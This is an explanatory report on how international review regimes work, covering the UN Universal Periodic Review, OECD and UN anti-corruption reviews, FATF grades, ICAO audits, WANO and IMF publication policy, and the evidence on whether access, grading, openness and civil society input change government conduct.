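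Carraro asked about compliance only in the interviews, because it is too hard to judge in a tick-box survey. Interviewees consistently said that the treaty bodies are more useful to a government that wants to improve, because they tell it what is wrong and what to do. But a government that doesn't want to improve, they said, can ignore this advice once the session ends, whereas the Universal Periodic Review at least makes inaction awkward. One interviewee thought most governments don't want to improve.

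Expert advice seems to have worked in some cases. Angola passed a law against domestic violence shortly after the Human Rights Committee, one of the treaty bodies, recommended a law to combat violence against women, and an interviewee said that people in the country confirmed the connection. Schoner, a political scientist at Princeton, finds that human rights practices can improve after treaty bodies uphold complaints from individual victims. But ruling on an individual complaint is closer to what a court does than to a periodic review.

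### Criticism from friends and rivals

Diplomats believe that the critic's identity matters. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten tested this using over 40,000 recommendations from the first two cycles of the Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008 and 2012. They examined whether four kinds of tie between the reviewing and reviewed states (similar positions in world politics, a formal military alliance, arms sales and aid) affected how severe a recommendation was and whether the reviewed state accepted it.

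States were easier on their partners, but when a partner did criticise, the reviewed state was more likely to accept its recommendation than one of the same substance from a country with weaker ties. Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a government that criticises a friend puts a useful relationship at risk, so the friend has reason to think the criticism is sincere. A rival risks nothing by criticising, and giving in to it can look like weakness. In China's 2018 review, for example, Mali and South Korea both recommended that China move towards ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. China accepted Mali's recommendation but only "noted" South Korea's, which commits it to nothing.

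Another possible explanation is that friends ask for things the state is happy to give. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), by Terman and Byun, lends this some support. It uses data from the same review and finds that states criticise adversaries on sensitive matters that could undermine a regime's power and legitimacy, and raise safer topics with friends. Terman and Voeten tried to account for this by comparing recommendations of similar severity on similar themes, but these categories are broad. Two recommendations can both call for specific action on prisons, and one can still be much easier to accept. A friendly diplomat may even clear the wording with the reviewed state first. The effect of friendship is probably real, but some of it may come from friends making easier requests.

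Terman's later book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, concludes from this research that friends and allies are the most effective critics but are often reluctant to speak up, while adversaries are quick to condemn and often provoke a backlash. A review that relies on volunteers will therefore get too little criticism from the countries most likely to be listened to. The OECD partly solves this by assigning countries as examiners, because an assigned country can't simply stay silent, though its criticism can still be gentle.

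*State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* finds that states with worse human rights records receive more recommendations, so leniency between friends doesn't make the review arbitrary. With almost two hundred possible reviewers, a country's friends can't stop all the others from criticising it. But the number of recommendations is a crude measure, and the public may learn little from a long list of mild ones. The interviewee who compared Finland with China was talking about the content of the recommendations, so the two findings are compatible.

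### Whether acceptance leads to action

Most of this research doesn't look at what happens after a state accepts a recommendation, and accepting one is easy. Milewicz and Goodin (2016), in *Deliberative Capacity Building through International Organizations*, are more hopeful. They argue that the Universal Periodic Review draws cooperative responses even from countries with poor records because every state takes part, the discussion is between equals, and the same states meet again a few years later. Their evidence is how states responded to the review's reports and recommendations, and a state can respond cooperatively without changing anything at home.

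UPR Info judged that, about two and a half years after a review, states had fully or partly implemented 48% of the recommendations they had accepted and 19% of those they had not. The gap suggests that acceptance helps predict what a government will do. It is poor evidence that the review caused the action, since governments may accept recommendations to do what they had already planned. Carraro similarly objects that UPR Info's studies leave out other influences on the government.

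People close to the process expect even less of the most closed countries. North Korea accepted no recommendations in its first review and over a hundred in its second, which one of Carraro's interviewees called "huge progress". That may be progress for a government that had refused to discuss the subject at all, but it isn't evidence that North Koreans became any freer.

The research on friendly critics has the same weakness. If states only sometimes act on the recommendations they accept, criticism from a friend may affect their conduct less than it affects acceptance, or not at all. Terman and Voeten acknowledge that they cannot determine how the review affects human rights practices at home.

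### The case for each model

The main argument for review by states is that it can influence governments that don't care what experts think. *More Honey Than Vinegar* (2016) defends the reliance on ordinary diplomacy as a sign that the human rights system has matured beyond a purely legal approach, and as a middle way between universal standards and national sovereignty. Critics reply that diplomats protect friendly governments. Terman and Voeten answer that political ties also create the pressure on governments, so a review without politics might be fairer but less effective.

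Review by other states works only when the government under review values its standing with them and takes part. In November 2025 the United States opted out of its review, according to CGLJ's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025), although every UN member had taken part in earlier rounds. The review gives other governments no means of reversing such a decision, and a powerful state's partners have the most to lose by complaining.

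Independent experts are better placed to identify what is wrong. A reluctant government can ignore their findings, but others can still use them. One of Carraro's interviewees described recommendations that led to action because "someone with power" picked them up as a credible and objective source. Carraro also cites research finding that the treaty bodies achieve most where people inside the country push for the same change. The effect of expert review therefore depends heavily on whether courts, campaigners or officials at home can use it. Where a government has silenced them, even accurate findings may achieve little.

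Permanent staff can apply one method to every country and draw on their memory of earlier reviews. The usual worry is that they will be cautious about criticising the largest member governments, because they depend on members for money, access and promotion. The IMF's experience partly supports this. In 2011 its own evaluation office examined why the Fund had given so little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. The office blamed several factors, including groupthink among economists, and found that some staff did not feel free to criticise the biggest economies. The OECD aid study offers more encouraging evidence that a secretariat can resist members' wishes, but it tested the choice of examiners, not what staff were willing to write.

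A hybrid review is meant to combine the accuracy of secretariat staff with pressure from other states. Aid donors seem content with theirs. *50 Years of Peer Reviews by the OECD's Development Assistance Committee* (2013), from the German research institute IDOS, reports that over three-quarters of committee members rated the quality of the reports as high or very high, and over 90% rated their effect on policy as at least medium. The secretariat counted 88% of recent recommendations as partly or fully implemented. These figures come from the people who run and undergo the reviews, and "partly" can mean almost any degree of implementation, so they are stronger evidence that members approve of the reviews than that the reviews get results.

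The hybrid also gives up recommendations attributed to individual states. The committee issues OECD aid reports jointly, so Italy received its recommendations from all its fellow donors, not from Germany or Iceland by name. If diplomats are right that a recommendation is hard to refuse because a state's name appears in brackets, a joint text loses some of that force. But it may carry more weight in another way, since a government can't dismiss it as one rival's complaint. How much weight depends on whether the reviewed state can weaken the text before the others adopt it. It also depends on who takes part, because specialists and career diplomats may behave differently, as they do in anti-corruption reviews.

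None of these studies compares a hybrid with the other models, so the claim that it combines their strengths is a plausible guess. The UN instead runs separate reviews side by side, and some of Carraro's interviewees thought this was how change usually happened. One diplomat said that a government can call one recommendation a mistake, but that this becomes harder when a committee of experts, other states and its own citizens have all identified the same problem.

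## What reviewers may see and who controls the report

Reviewers can judge only what they are allowed to see, and in some regimes the reviewed state must also approve their report. The UN anti-corruption review gives the reviewed state far more control over the evidence and the text than the OECD's Working Group on Bribery does, although the two have similar formal procedures. In both, officials from two other countries study a government's answers to a questionnaire and write a report with help from a secretariat.

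### Access to people and evidence

A review that relies on the government's own account is cheap and may be enough to establish what the law is, but it is much less useful for showing whether prosecutors apply it.

The OECD's Phase 4 Monitoring Guide (2023) covers the round of bribery reviews that began in 2016. Under the guide, every country agrees to a visit, normally of two to four days. The reviewers decide its length after consulting the government, and the two sides agree a programme. The government must make available every official the reviewers ask to meet, but need only use its "best endeavours" to bring in people from outside government. The OECD also invites companies and civil society groups to volunteer for these meetings. Government representatives may sit in on them but should not intervene, though even a silent official could make a local business owner or campaigner more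 guarded.

Reviewers question several agencies and compare the answers, which may reveal, for instance, that police and prosecutors interpret a law differently. A questionnaire is less likely to reveal this, because the ministry that coordinates the reply can remove the differences before sending it. OECD staff also do their own research and ask other member countries how well the reviewed state cooperates with them on bribery cases.

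A government does not have to disclose information that its own laws protect, but it should discuss alternatives with the reviewers, such as describing a case orally. It gains little by keeping important people away, because the Working Group can consider evaluating the country again if poor attendance prevents the reviewers from reaching a judgement.

The UN rules are much more protective of the reviewed state. Under the terms of reference published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2009), reviewers may visit only if the state agrees, and the state plans and organises the visit. It can choose a meeting in Vienna instead, or decline both. The accompanying guidelines say reviewers should ask only questions that add to information the state has already provided, and should not voice personal opinions. Reviewers may draw on reports by other anti-corruption bodies to which the state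 belongs. Voluntary contributions, not the regular UN budget, pay for visits.

For *The authority of peer reviews among states*, Jongen (2018) interviewed 45 officials involved in the two reviews or in GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group. One UN official said of access to information, "we are at the mercy of the state party under review".

Most states agree to some kind of meeting. The UNCAC Coalition's *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)* describes visits as common practice. ICCLR's *Celebrating 10 Years of the UNCAC IRM* (2020) counts 237 visits and joint meetings, and reports that 97% of the parties had taken part in at least one. That figure includes meetings in Vienna, where reviewers have little chance of hearing from local prosecutors or journalists. Control over the programme may therefore matter more in practice than the right to refuse a visit, although the governments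 with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse.

Some African and Asia-Pacific delegates told Jongen that fewer states would join if visits were compulsory. This is a serious objection for a review meant to cover the whole world, because a state that stays out reveals nothing. There is also little direct evidence that compulsory visits change conduct by themselves. Phase 2 of the bribery reviews required them, and bribery did not detectably fall. The stronger argument for visits is that they make reports more accurate.

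### Laws or results

A delegate who took part in the UN review told Jongen that its reports may describe a country's laws very accurately without revealing much about how well it fights corruption. The UN guidelines ask reviewers to cover practice as well as law, but reviewers depend on the country under review for most of their evidence about practice.

This may change only slightly in the next phase, which starts in 2027. According to the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM*, the parties agreed in December 2025 that reviews should follow up earlier findings and cover "implementation in practice". But the reviewed state will choose which examples of results to share. The Coalition wanted governments to supply statistics, audits and enforcement details, and reviewers to be free to raise new problems themselves. The analysis reports no change to the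 rules on consent to visits or agreement on the text. The parties planned to adopt a new questionnaire and report template in November 2026, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Finalizing the UNCAC IRM next phase key review documents* (2026).

The Working Group on Bribery looks at individual cases. The Anti-Bribery Convention forbids governments to let relations with another country influence a bribery investigation, and reviewers can hardly check whether a government has complied without knowing who the suspects were and why a case ended. They therefore collect details of allegations, charges and penalties, but keep confidential information out of the published report.

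### How graded reviews work

Neither of these reviews gives a country an overall grade, and the UN rules forbid any form of ranking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, gives each country 51 grades. Forty cover legal compliance, one for each FATF Recommendation. The other 11 cover effectiveness, meaning how far the country achieves results such as convicting money launderers and confiscating criminals' money.

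FATF grades a country's laws and their effectiveness separately because a country can have excellent laws that nobody uses. The left-hand column below shows the legal grades as summarised by the website FinIntegrity. The effectiveness grades depend on how much improvement a country still needs.

| Legal compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: minor improvements needed |
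| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: fundamental improvements needed |

Assessors mostly reach a legal grade by comparing a country's laws and powers with a list of criteria. Grading effectiveness takes more judgement. Under the method that FATF (2022) adopted for its current round, assessors begin with the money-laundering risks the country faces. They use the government's own risk assessment but should not accept it uncritically, and they must explain any disagreement with it in the report. They then give more weight to the parts of the economy where the risk is greatest. A country with a huge banking sector and a few small casinos will do badly if its banks ignore suspicious payments, however well it polices the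 casinos. Weak courts or political instability can help explain a poor result but do not excuse it.

Latvia was the first country to receive a report under this method, after a visit from 4 to 15 November 2024 (eucrim, 2026). Singapore received a grade of "substantial" for effectiveness on seven outcomes and "moderate" on four (Mothership, 2026). Such grades are easy to compare, but different teams may draw the line between "moderate" and "substantial" in different places. FATF's members discuss each report before adopting it, and the report then goes through a further check for quality and consistency. The reports on Canada and Türkiye, which members adopted in June 2026, had to pass this check before publication (FATF, 2026).

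Aviation audits produce a percentage instead. Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) work through several hundred questions about how a state supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

The questions fall under eight headings, which ICAO calls critical elements. Five concern what a state has set up: its aviation law, detailed regulations, aviation authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three concern what it does with them, namely licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems. ICAO can check many corrections to the first five from documents, but it generally needs to visit to confirm that inspections are taking place.

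A percentage leaves auditors less discretion than FATF's grades do, but it gives every question the same weight, so a state can raise its score by updating several manuals while it still has too few inspectors. ICAO partly makes up for this by separately flagging "significant safety concerns", which even a state with a respectable score can have. The score also measures the state's supervision, not how often its airlines crash. Accidents are so rare that a small country with poor supervision can go years without one.

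### Whether grades move governments

The best-known research on public grades concerns the US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report, which sorts countries into three tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. In 2004 the department added a watch list for middle-tier countries at risk of dropping to the bottom tier. The first report, in 2001, covered only 82 countries, and others were added later. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons could therefore compare countries in the report with those not yet included, and countries on the watch list with those that had better grades. They followed countries year by year and measured whether each one made trafficking a crime.

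Countries were more likely to do so once they appeared in the report, and even more likely if they were on the watch list. This is good evidence that governments respond to grades, but the countries were not selected at random. The State Department initially included only those with a significant number of known victims, and these may already have been under pressure to act. The lowest grade can also cost a country some American aid, so a government may fear for its budget as well as its reputation. These grades come from one powerful state, and a committee of equals may not have the same influence.

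The study also measured only implementation. A government can pass a trafficking law to improve its grade and never use it. The main objection to grading is that states learn to raise their scores in this way without improving their conduct.

Once a rank matters, governments have a reason to press the people who calculate it. One example is the World Bank's *Doing Business* index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found in *The Power of Ranking* that governments changed their regulations in response to the index and that some reorganised their bureaucracies around it. India's government openly set out to climb the table, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. But the Bank measured India's performance only in Mumbai and Delhi, so reforms elsewhere in the country did nothing for its rank. In 2021 the Bank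 abandoned the index after finding irregularities in its data, including one that had lifted China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition.

FATF's own figures show a large gap between laws and results. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported from a FATF review that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, while only 21% were effective. Governments may have passed laws for show, but training investigators and winning convictions also takes longer than passing a statute. FATF's rules for updating grades add to the gap. A country that fixes its laws can apply for a better legal grade between full reviews, but it normally has to wait for the next full review to improve its effectiveness grades.

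Grading results makes this kind of gaming harder but does not prevent it. A police force judged on convictions can pursue simple cases and leave the big launderers alone. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* acknowledges the problem, and the current method directs assessors to the areas of highest risk rather than those where convictions are easy to get. It will be clearer whether this works once more countries have been through the new round.

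Grades are not essential. Researchers link Phase 3 of the OECD reviews to a fall in bribery, and those reviews produced detailed written reports with no overall score. A grade seems most useful for getting the attention of ministers and investors who will never read a detailed report, as long as it rewards results and comes with an explanation of what to fix.

### Who has the last word

In the Working Group on Bribery, OECD staff draft the report and the examiners decide on revisions. The reviewed state then sends corrections and comments, which the examiners must consider but need not accept. If the examiners disagree with each other or with the staff about a recommendation, the draft must record the disagreement so that the whole group can settle it. Members go through the report three times, with private sessions in between to negotiate the wording. They then adopt the report by consensus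 minus one, though the reviewed state has a right to have its views fully reflected in the text.

In the UN review, the report is final only when the reviewers and the reviewed state agree on it. If they disagree, they are supposed to continue a "constructive dialogue", and the rules provide no way to break a deadlock. Other governments never debate the individual report, so they have little chance to notice if a criticism has been removed. Several delegates told Jongen they had the impression that states could edit their own reports, and delegates generally rated these reports as less accurate than those of the OECD group or GRECO. These views are evidence of distrust more than of tampering, because most delegates don't see how other countries' reports are produced.

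Delegates from some African and Asia-Pacific countries defended the UN rule. They argued that a government is more likely to act on a report it has agreed to, and one feared that unconstrained reviewers would criticise a country's political system. Agreement probably helps when a government wants to improve but lacks money or expertise. It helps much less when the government mainly wants a finding removed. Jongen's study does not test which kind of report leads to more reform.

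A weakness of consensus minus one is that every member except the reviewed state keeps a veto. Delegates told Jongen that a recommendation to one country becomes a standard for the next, which gives members a selfish reason to resist it. Some admitted to going easy on neighbours or on countries with similar legal systems. The United States, which sends large and well-prepared delegations to the OECD group, has more influence than most members, though several delegates thought its influence also made the group tougher on laggards.

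Jongen's interviewees say the plenary limits this mutual protection, because delegates whose own countries have received a demanding recommendation insist that others get it too. This works only if every member sees the draft and has time to argue about it. A regime that dropped the veto but let a small group settle the text in private would lose much of the benefit.

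## What is published and what stays confidential

A government that can't change a report may still be able to stop the public from reading it. Each regime sets separate disclosure rules for the evidence reviewers collect, the discussion among states, the report and the reviewed state's reply. A published report gives voters and investors information they can use. Delegates may be less willing to admit mistakes or criticise an ally if the discussion is public.

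### The rules of each regime

The Universal Periodic Review is open at every stage, while WANO, the association of nuclear power companies, publishes none of its findings. The anti-corruption reviews fall between the two:

| Regime | Evidence | Discussion | Report | State's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review | Public | Webcast | Public | Public |
| Working Group on Bribery | Mostly confidential | Closed | Public | Reflected in the report |
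| GRECO | Confidential | Closed | Summary; full report if the state asks | Published with the full report |
| UN anti-corruption review | Self-assessment public if the state agrees | None in plenary | Summary; full report if the state agrees | None needed, as the state approves the text |
| WANO | Confidential | Closed | Confidential | Confidential |

According to U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, full publication is compulsory in both the Universal Periodic Review and the OECD's bribery reviews. Anyone can watch the human rights discussion online, but the Working Group on Bribery meets in private.

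Under GRECO's *Rules of Procedure* (2024), evaluation reports are confidential. GRECO may publish a summary on its own authority, but it publishes the full report, with the state's comments, only when that state asks. Most members do ask, so GRECO is more open in practice than its rules require, though a government that dislikes its report can keep the full text confidential. GRECO needs no permission to publish a declaration that a member has failed to comply.

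In the UN anti-corruption review, a substantial minority of governments do not publish the full report. The UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful transparent and inclusive UNCAC reviews* (2025) counts 77 completed reviews, of which 48 led to a published full report. Only 13 governments had published their self-assessments, so outsiders can seldom compare what a government claimed with what the reviewers concluded. The UNCAC Coalition notes that the resolution on the next phase only encourages governments to publish their reports "or parts of them".

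Both the IAEA and WANO can review a nuclear power plant. They look at much the same things and share methods and sometimes staff. The IAEA normally publishes what its teams find, although the host government can ask it not to. WANO keeps its reports confidential under an agreement it signs with every member, and outsiders with a legitimate reason to see a report must sign one too.

### What participants think openness does

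*Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?* (Carraro and Jongen, 2018) studied the effects of openness through an online survey and 43 interviews with people involved in the Universal Periodic Review or the UN anti-corruption review. It concluded that openness increases the pressure participants perceive but makes it harder for states to learn from one another. Openness also does not seem to ensure that reviewers treat all states equally.

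The first two results are easy to understand. Delegates who speak on a webcast have an audience at home, so they have little reason to volunteer that a policy failed. The third is more surprising. States still review their friends leniently in the Universal Periodic Review, even though it publishes everything. One argument for publishing reports is that anyone can then compare how reviewers treated different countries, but outsiders who see the favouritism can't do anything about it.

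Like other surveys of participants, this one can't show whether governments changed their conduct. The two reviews also differ in much more than openness. Diplomats do most of the talking in one and anti-corruption officials in the other, and specialists who do the same job may learn more from one another whether or not the review is public. A better test would compare the same review before and after its publication rules changed. The IMF and the aviation audits come closest to allowing this comparison.

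### Whether secrecy makes people candid

WANO argues that secrecy makes its reviews tougher. Peter Prozesky, its chief executive at the time, says in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" when nobody outside will read the report. He also fears that power station staff would be less open about their weaknesses if findings got out, so WANO keeps even its praise confidential. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish reviews as the IAEA does. They decided to be open about how and why WANO works but to keep its findings confidential.

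Secrecy prevents outsiders from testing this in the obvious way, by comparing WANO and IAEA reports on the same plant. The argument therefore depends largely on the word of the organisation that benefits from it. It is still plausible for this kind of review, because an operator who admits to skipping a safety check has a lot to lose and is telling reviewers something they might never have discovered. Candour matters less when reviewers can find the answer themselves, such as whether a country has passed a law.

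WANO's reviews rely on pressure within the industry. Since Fukushima, WANO has rated each plant it reviews on a scale of one to five. The rating compares the plant's overall safety with that of the rest of the world's nuclear industry (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018), and WANO shares it confidentially with the company's chief executive. WANO told the EPRI Journal (2017) that it wanted chief executives to discuss their ratings with one another. Chief executives also compare the industry's performance at a closed meeting every two years, which Prozesky says puts pressure on those who need to improve.

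The chief executives who feel this pressure can order repairs and pay for them, unlike most delegates in a review of governments. Nuclear companies also have an unusually strong interest in one another's safety, because a serious accident at any plant can turn voters and regulators against nuclear power everywhere. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, Prozesky calls peer pressure and collective responsibility "a huge part" of what makes WANO work.

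Insurers may add to the pressure. In the United States, the industry's own insurer considers ratings by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body similar to WANO, when it sets premiums. It is less clear whether WANO's ratings affect premiums elsewhere. National regulators can also order a plant to close, so WANO isn't the only check on a company that ignores bad results. A confidential review of governments would usually have no regulator to back it up.

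The IMF publishes nearly all its country reports and has asked those involved whether the reports remain candid. In 2023 it surveyed the economists who lead its country visits, known as mission chiefs, along with national authorities and the directors who represent members on its Board. Of the mission chiefs who replied, 83% said they had felt no pressure from their own managers to water down a report, and 74% had felt none from national authorities or directors' offices. But nearly half said that sensitive subjects, or the need to stay on good terms with the authorities, could make reports less candid. Of the authorities that replied, 48% thought political sensitivities might have led to softer reports, according to the IMF's account of the surveys.

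These answers suggest that published reports are somewhat less candid, but they don't show that publication is the cause. An economist who has to return to the same finance ministry next year has reason to be tactful even in a confidential report. Only 39% of the authorities answered, and those with strong feelings about the policy may have been the most likely to respond.

The IMF also has rules to protect its staff's judgement. The *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) explains that staff do not show a draft report to the government before it goes to the Board. The government can afterwards ask the Fund to delete material that could upset markets or reveal a policy too early, but political embarrassment is not a valid reason. The share of published country reports with deletions fell from about 21% in 2009–12 to 12% in 2014–22, partly because banking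 problems became less sensitive after the financial crisis.

### When the IMF began to publish

Until the late 1990s, the IMF treated its country reports as highly confidential, because staff used private talks with senior officials to question governments' forecasts. Several emerging economies then went through financial crises that many people blamed partly on hidden information, such as the true state of Korean banks. In 1999 the Fund began a trial of publishing country reports with the government's consent, and in 2001 it made this permanent.

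In *Does Transparency Pay?*, Glennerster and Shin (2008) used this change to test whether openness lowers the cost of government borrowing. They followed 23 emerging economies from 1999 to mid-2002 and measured each one's credit spread, the extra interest it paid compared with the United States.

Governments prefer to publish reports that contain good news, and good news lowers borrowing costs anyway, so simply comparing countries that published with those that didn't would be misleading. Glennerster and Shin used the IMF's calendar to get around this problem. The Fund discussed most countries about every 12 months, so when a government first had to decide whether to publish depended mainly on the date of its previous discussion. Colombia and Poland, for example, both published at their first opportunity, but Colombia's came in December 1999 and Poland's in March 2000. Glennerster and Shin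 combined this timetable with characteristics that predated the change, such as a country's income and legal system, to predict when each government would publish. They could then see whether its spread fell more around the predicted date than spreads elsewhere did.

Their main finding is that spreads fell by 11% on average when countries adopted three reforms: publishing the IMF's country report, publishing assessments of institutions such as banking supervision, and releasing better statistics. A typical country in the sample would save about 0.28% of national income a year. Countries that had been more secretive gained more, as did those with small debt markets, where investors have less reason to do their own research.

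However, the 11% figure comes from the simpler version of the analysis, which uses the dates when countries actually adopted the reforms. The version that uses predicted dates gives a fall of 50%. Glennerster and Shin had expected this correction to shrink the estimate, and admit they have no convincing explanation for the increase. They also stress that the larger figure is imprecise. The study is therefore better evidence that spreads fell than of the size of the fall.

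Moretti examined the same reforms and got different results. Changes in a country's spread tend to carry over from one period to the next, and Moretti warns that researchers who ignore this can be far too confident in their findings. Glennerster and Shin did adjust for it, so the warning alone doesn't settle the disagreement. Moretti's preliminary analysis of countries that published at their first opportunity suggests that an effect appears only after six months.

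Even if borrowing did become cheaper, governments may not have reformed. Glennerster and Shin suggest that lenders may charge less simply because they know more, or because they expect a government to manage its budget better once the public can read the IMF's criticism. Only the second explanation involves a change in conduct, and the study doesn't separate the two. The finding is also hard to apply to other subjects, since few investors will change the interest rate they demand after reading a review of a country's prisons.

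### When aviation audits went public

ICAO opened up its safety audits in stages. The first audits were strictly confidential. It made audits compulsory in 1999, then circulated summaries, and in 2005 began sharing full reports with other governments. In March 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to post results on ICAO's public website (ICAO, *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency*, 2006).

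Much of the improvement that ICAO measured came before that last step. *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight* (Blumenkron, 2009) reports figures for 152 states that auditors had visited twice by mid-2004. The average share of requirements that these states had not put into effect fell from 29.3% at the first audit to 13.3% at the follow-up. The worldwide rate of fatal accidents on scheduled flights also fell, from 1.3 per million departures in 1994–99 to 0.8 in 2000–04, although it rose in Africa and the Middle East.

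Blumenkron credits much of the progress to transparency. That may be right if transparency includes telling other governments, but public pressure can hardly explain the progress, because ICAO's progress reports in those years mostly gave totals without naming countries. In 2004, however, ICAO named eight states that had not submitted a plan to correct their failings. The audits themselves may have been enough for many governments, since auditors told them what was wrong and came back to check. About a quarter of states made less progress than expected, mostly because they lacked resources, which publicity does not provide.

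Other governments can also act on an audit without public pressure. American and European authorities restrict airlines from countries whose supervision they consider inadequate, so an aviation ministry has a strong reason to care what other governments read in its audit. Blumenkron was writing less than a year after the March 2008 deadline for public posting, too soon to measure what posting added.

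The two sides in 2006 disagreed about who would use the information. In a working paper for the conference (ICAO, 2006), opponents of publication objected that ordinary readers could misunderstand technical audits and that others might deliberately misrepresent them. They preferred to share results among governments on a secure website. William Voss, a senior ICAO official, told the aviation journalist Learmount that secrecy "hides the heroes", such as Tanzania and Cape Verde, which had improved a great deal at little expense.

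As a compromise, every state had to publish something but could choose between a full report and a one-page chart. The reports posted by mid-2008 averaged 152 pages and described problems such as understaffed authorities and parliaments that held up new regulations. The chart showed only where a country stood on a scale of one to ten for each of the eight critical elements, next to the world average. AeroSafety World (2008) found results online for 28 of ICAO's 190 members, and half of these had posted only the chart. Another 47 states had said they would do the same. They included Australia, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, all of which had released a full summary report after their previous audit. Compulsory disclosure made states that had published nothing before publish something, but the chart option let more open states disclose less than they had before.

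### Closed evidence, open findings

A common compromise, which the Working Group on Bribery uses, is to keep interviews and case files confidential but publish the conclusions. Prosecutors can tell reviewers why they dropped a case without their explanation appearing in the press, and the public still learns whether the country enforces its law.

The compromise works badly when a finding reveals the evidence behind it. If a country has had only one foreign bribery case, even a carefully worded criticism may identify the company or the official who spoke to the reviewers. Some findings are also dangerous to publish. ICAO keeps its aviation security audits confidential, unlike its safety audits, because a published weakness could help someone plan an attack.

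Keeping the evidence confidential also does little to reassure people who fear the conclusion. Even a plant manager who doesn't mind who reads the interview notes will mind a public report that calls the plant unsafe. If WANO is right about how managers behave, they will be somewhat less candid with reviewers whose findings are published, however well the reviewers protect their sources.

Outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether reviewers found no problem or agreed to leave one out. This is a particular weakness of the UN anti-corruption review, in which the reviewed state must approve the text. Showing the draft to other governments is a partial check. GRECO sends each draft to every member at least two weeks before the meeting that adopts it.

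A state that controls publication can release the flattering parts of a report and withhold the rest. Reports by the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee (CPT) on its visits to prisons and police stations are confidential in principle, but if a government publishes only part of one, the committee may publish all of it. The UN review has no such safeguard, and its new resolution expressly invites partial publication.

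Governments can also weaken a report by delaying it. At the IMF, about 12% of country reports in 2014–22 came out more than 28 days after the Board had discussed them. In the later years, for which detailed records exist, about nine in ten of these late reports had no outstanding request for changes after 28 days, so the Fund was mostly waiting for permission to publish. In 2024, its Board agreed to set a time limit for governments to announce their decision and to make those decisions public.

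Whether reports are published by default may matter more than whether governments have the right to refuse. IMF members can refuse publication, but the Fund calls it "voluntary but presumed" and normally publishes unless the government objects. It published about 96% of country reports in 2014–22. In the UN anti-corruption review, where governments have to choose to publish, they have released 62% of full reports. The comparison is rough because IMF members have other reasons to publish. Withholding a report may alarm a government's lenders, and the Fund's management will not normally recommend a loan unless the borrower agrees to publication. Even so, keeping a report confidential is harder when a government has to object openly by a deadline than when it can do nothing.

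## Input from civil society and other outsiders

Publication helps campaigners, companies and journalists only once a review is over. In many regimes, reviewers also hear from them earlier, because governments seldom disclose their own failures unprompted and visiting officials may not know what to ask. Outsiders may be able to submit written evidence, meet the reviewers during a visit, attend the session where the report is discussed, and check afterwards whether the government has acted.

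### Ways into a review

| Regime | Written evidence | Visit | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review | Any group may send it; UN staff summarise it | No visit | Accredited groups may comment when the Human Rights Council adopts the report |
| Treaty bodies | Any group may send a shadow report | No visit | Groups may watch but not speak |
| Working Group on Bribery | OECD staff invite it | Reviewers meet outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
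| UN anti-corruption review | No general invitation | The reviewed state decides whom reviewers meet | Closed to outsiders |

For each Universal Periodic Review, UN staff condense everything that outsiders send them into a ten-page summary. Storey and Oleschuk (2024) report in *Strengthening Implementation of Recommendations from the UN's Universal Periodic Review* that 68 organisations made submissions for Indonesia's 2022 review. One Indonesian group told Storey and Oleschuk that staff had used only one sentence of its report, and that it would have chosen a different one. The British group Just Fair says diplomats generally read only the summary, so it also sends them two-page briefings.

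Only states can make recommendations in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), so civil society groups have to persuade a government to take up their concerns. Many try to do this at meetings that UPR Info hosts in Geneva a month before the review. Storey and Oleschuk cite research on the first cycle which found that states' recommendations reflected what groups had asked for, though some states might have raised the same subjects anyway.

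Treaty body members can work from shadow reports, in which civil society groups give their own account of a country alongside the government's. IWRAW's *Shadow Reporting to UN Treaty Bodies*, a guide for women's rights groups, suggests using these reports to raise subjects the government has left out or to correct misleading claims. Groups can't speak while the Human Rights Committee examines a country, but according to Stop Violence Against Women, a website for campaigners, the committee encourages them to report afterwards on what the government has done.

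The Working Group on Bribery needs input from outsiders partly because it relies on governments' own enforcement figures. The International Bar Association's *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* points out that a lack of enforcement is harder to detect than enforcement and shows up late in official statistics. A journalist or defence lawyer may know of an allegation that prosecutors never pursued. The association therefore wants reviewers to consult outsiders throughout the cycle, not only during visits.

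Outsiders can also influence the design of the bribery reviews. The OECD revised its procedures for Phase 4 after consulting companies in December 2014. Corruption Watch's *Planning for OECD Phase 4 is under way* reported that Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, asked for business and civil society to have equal access to such consultations. For Phase 5, the OECD invited both business and civil society to a meeting on 24 June 2026 (OECD 2026).

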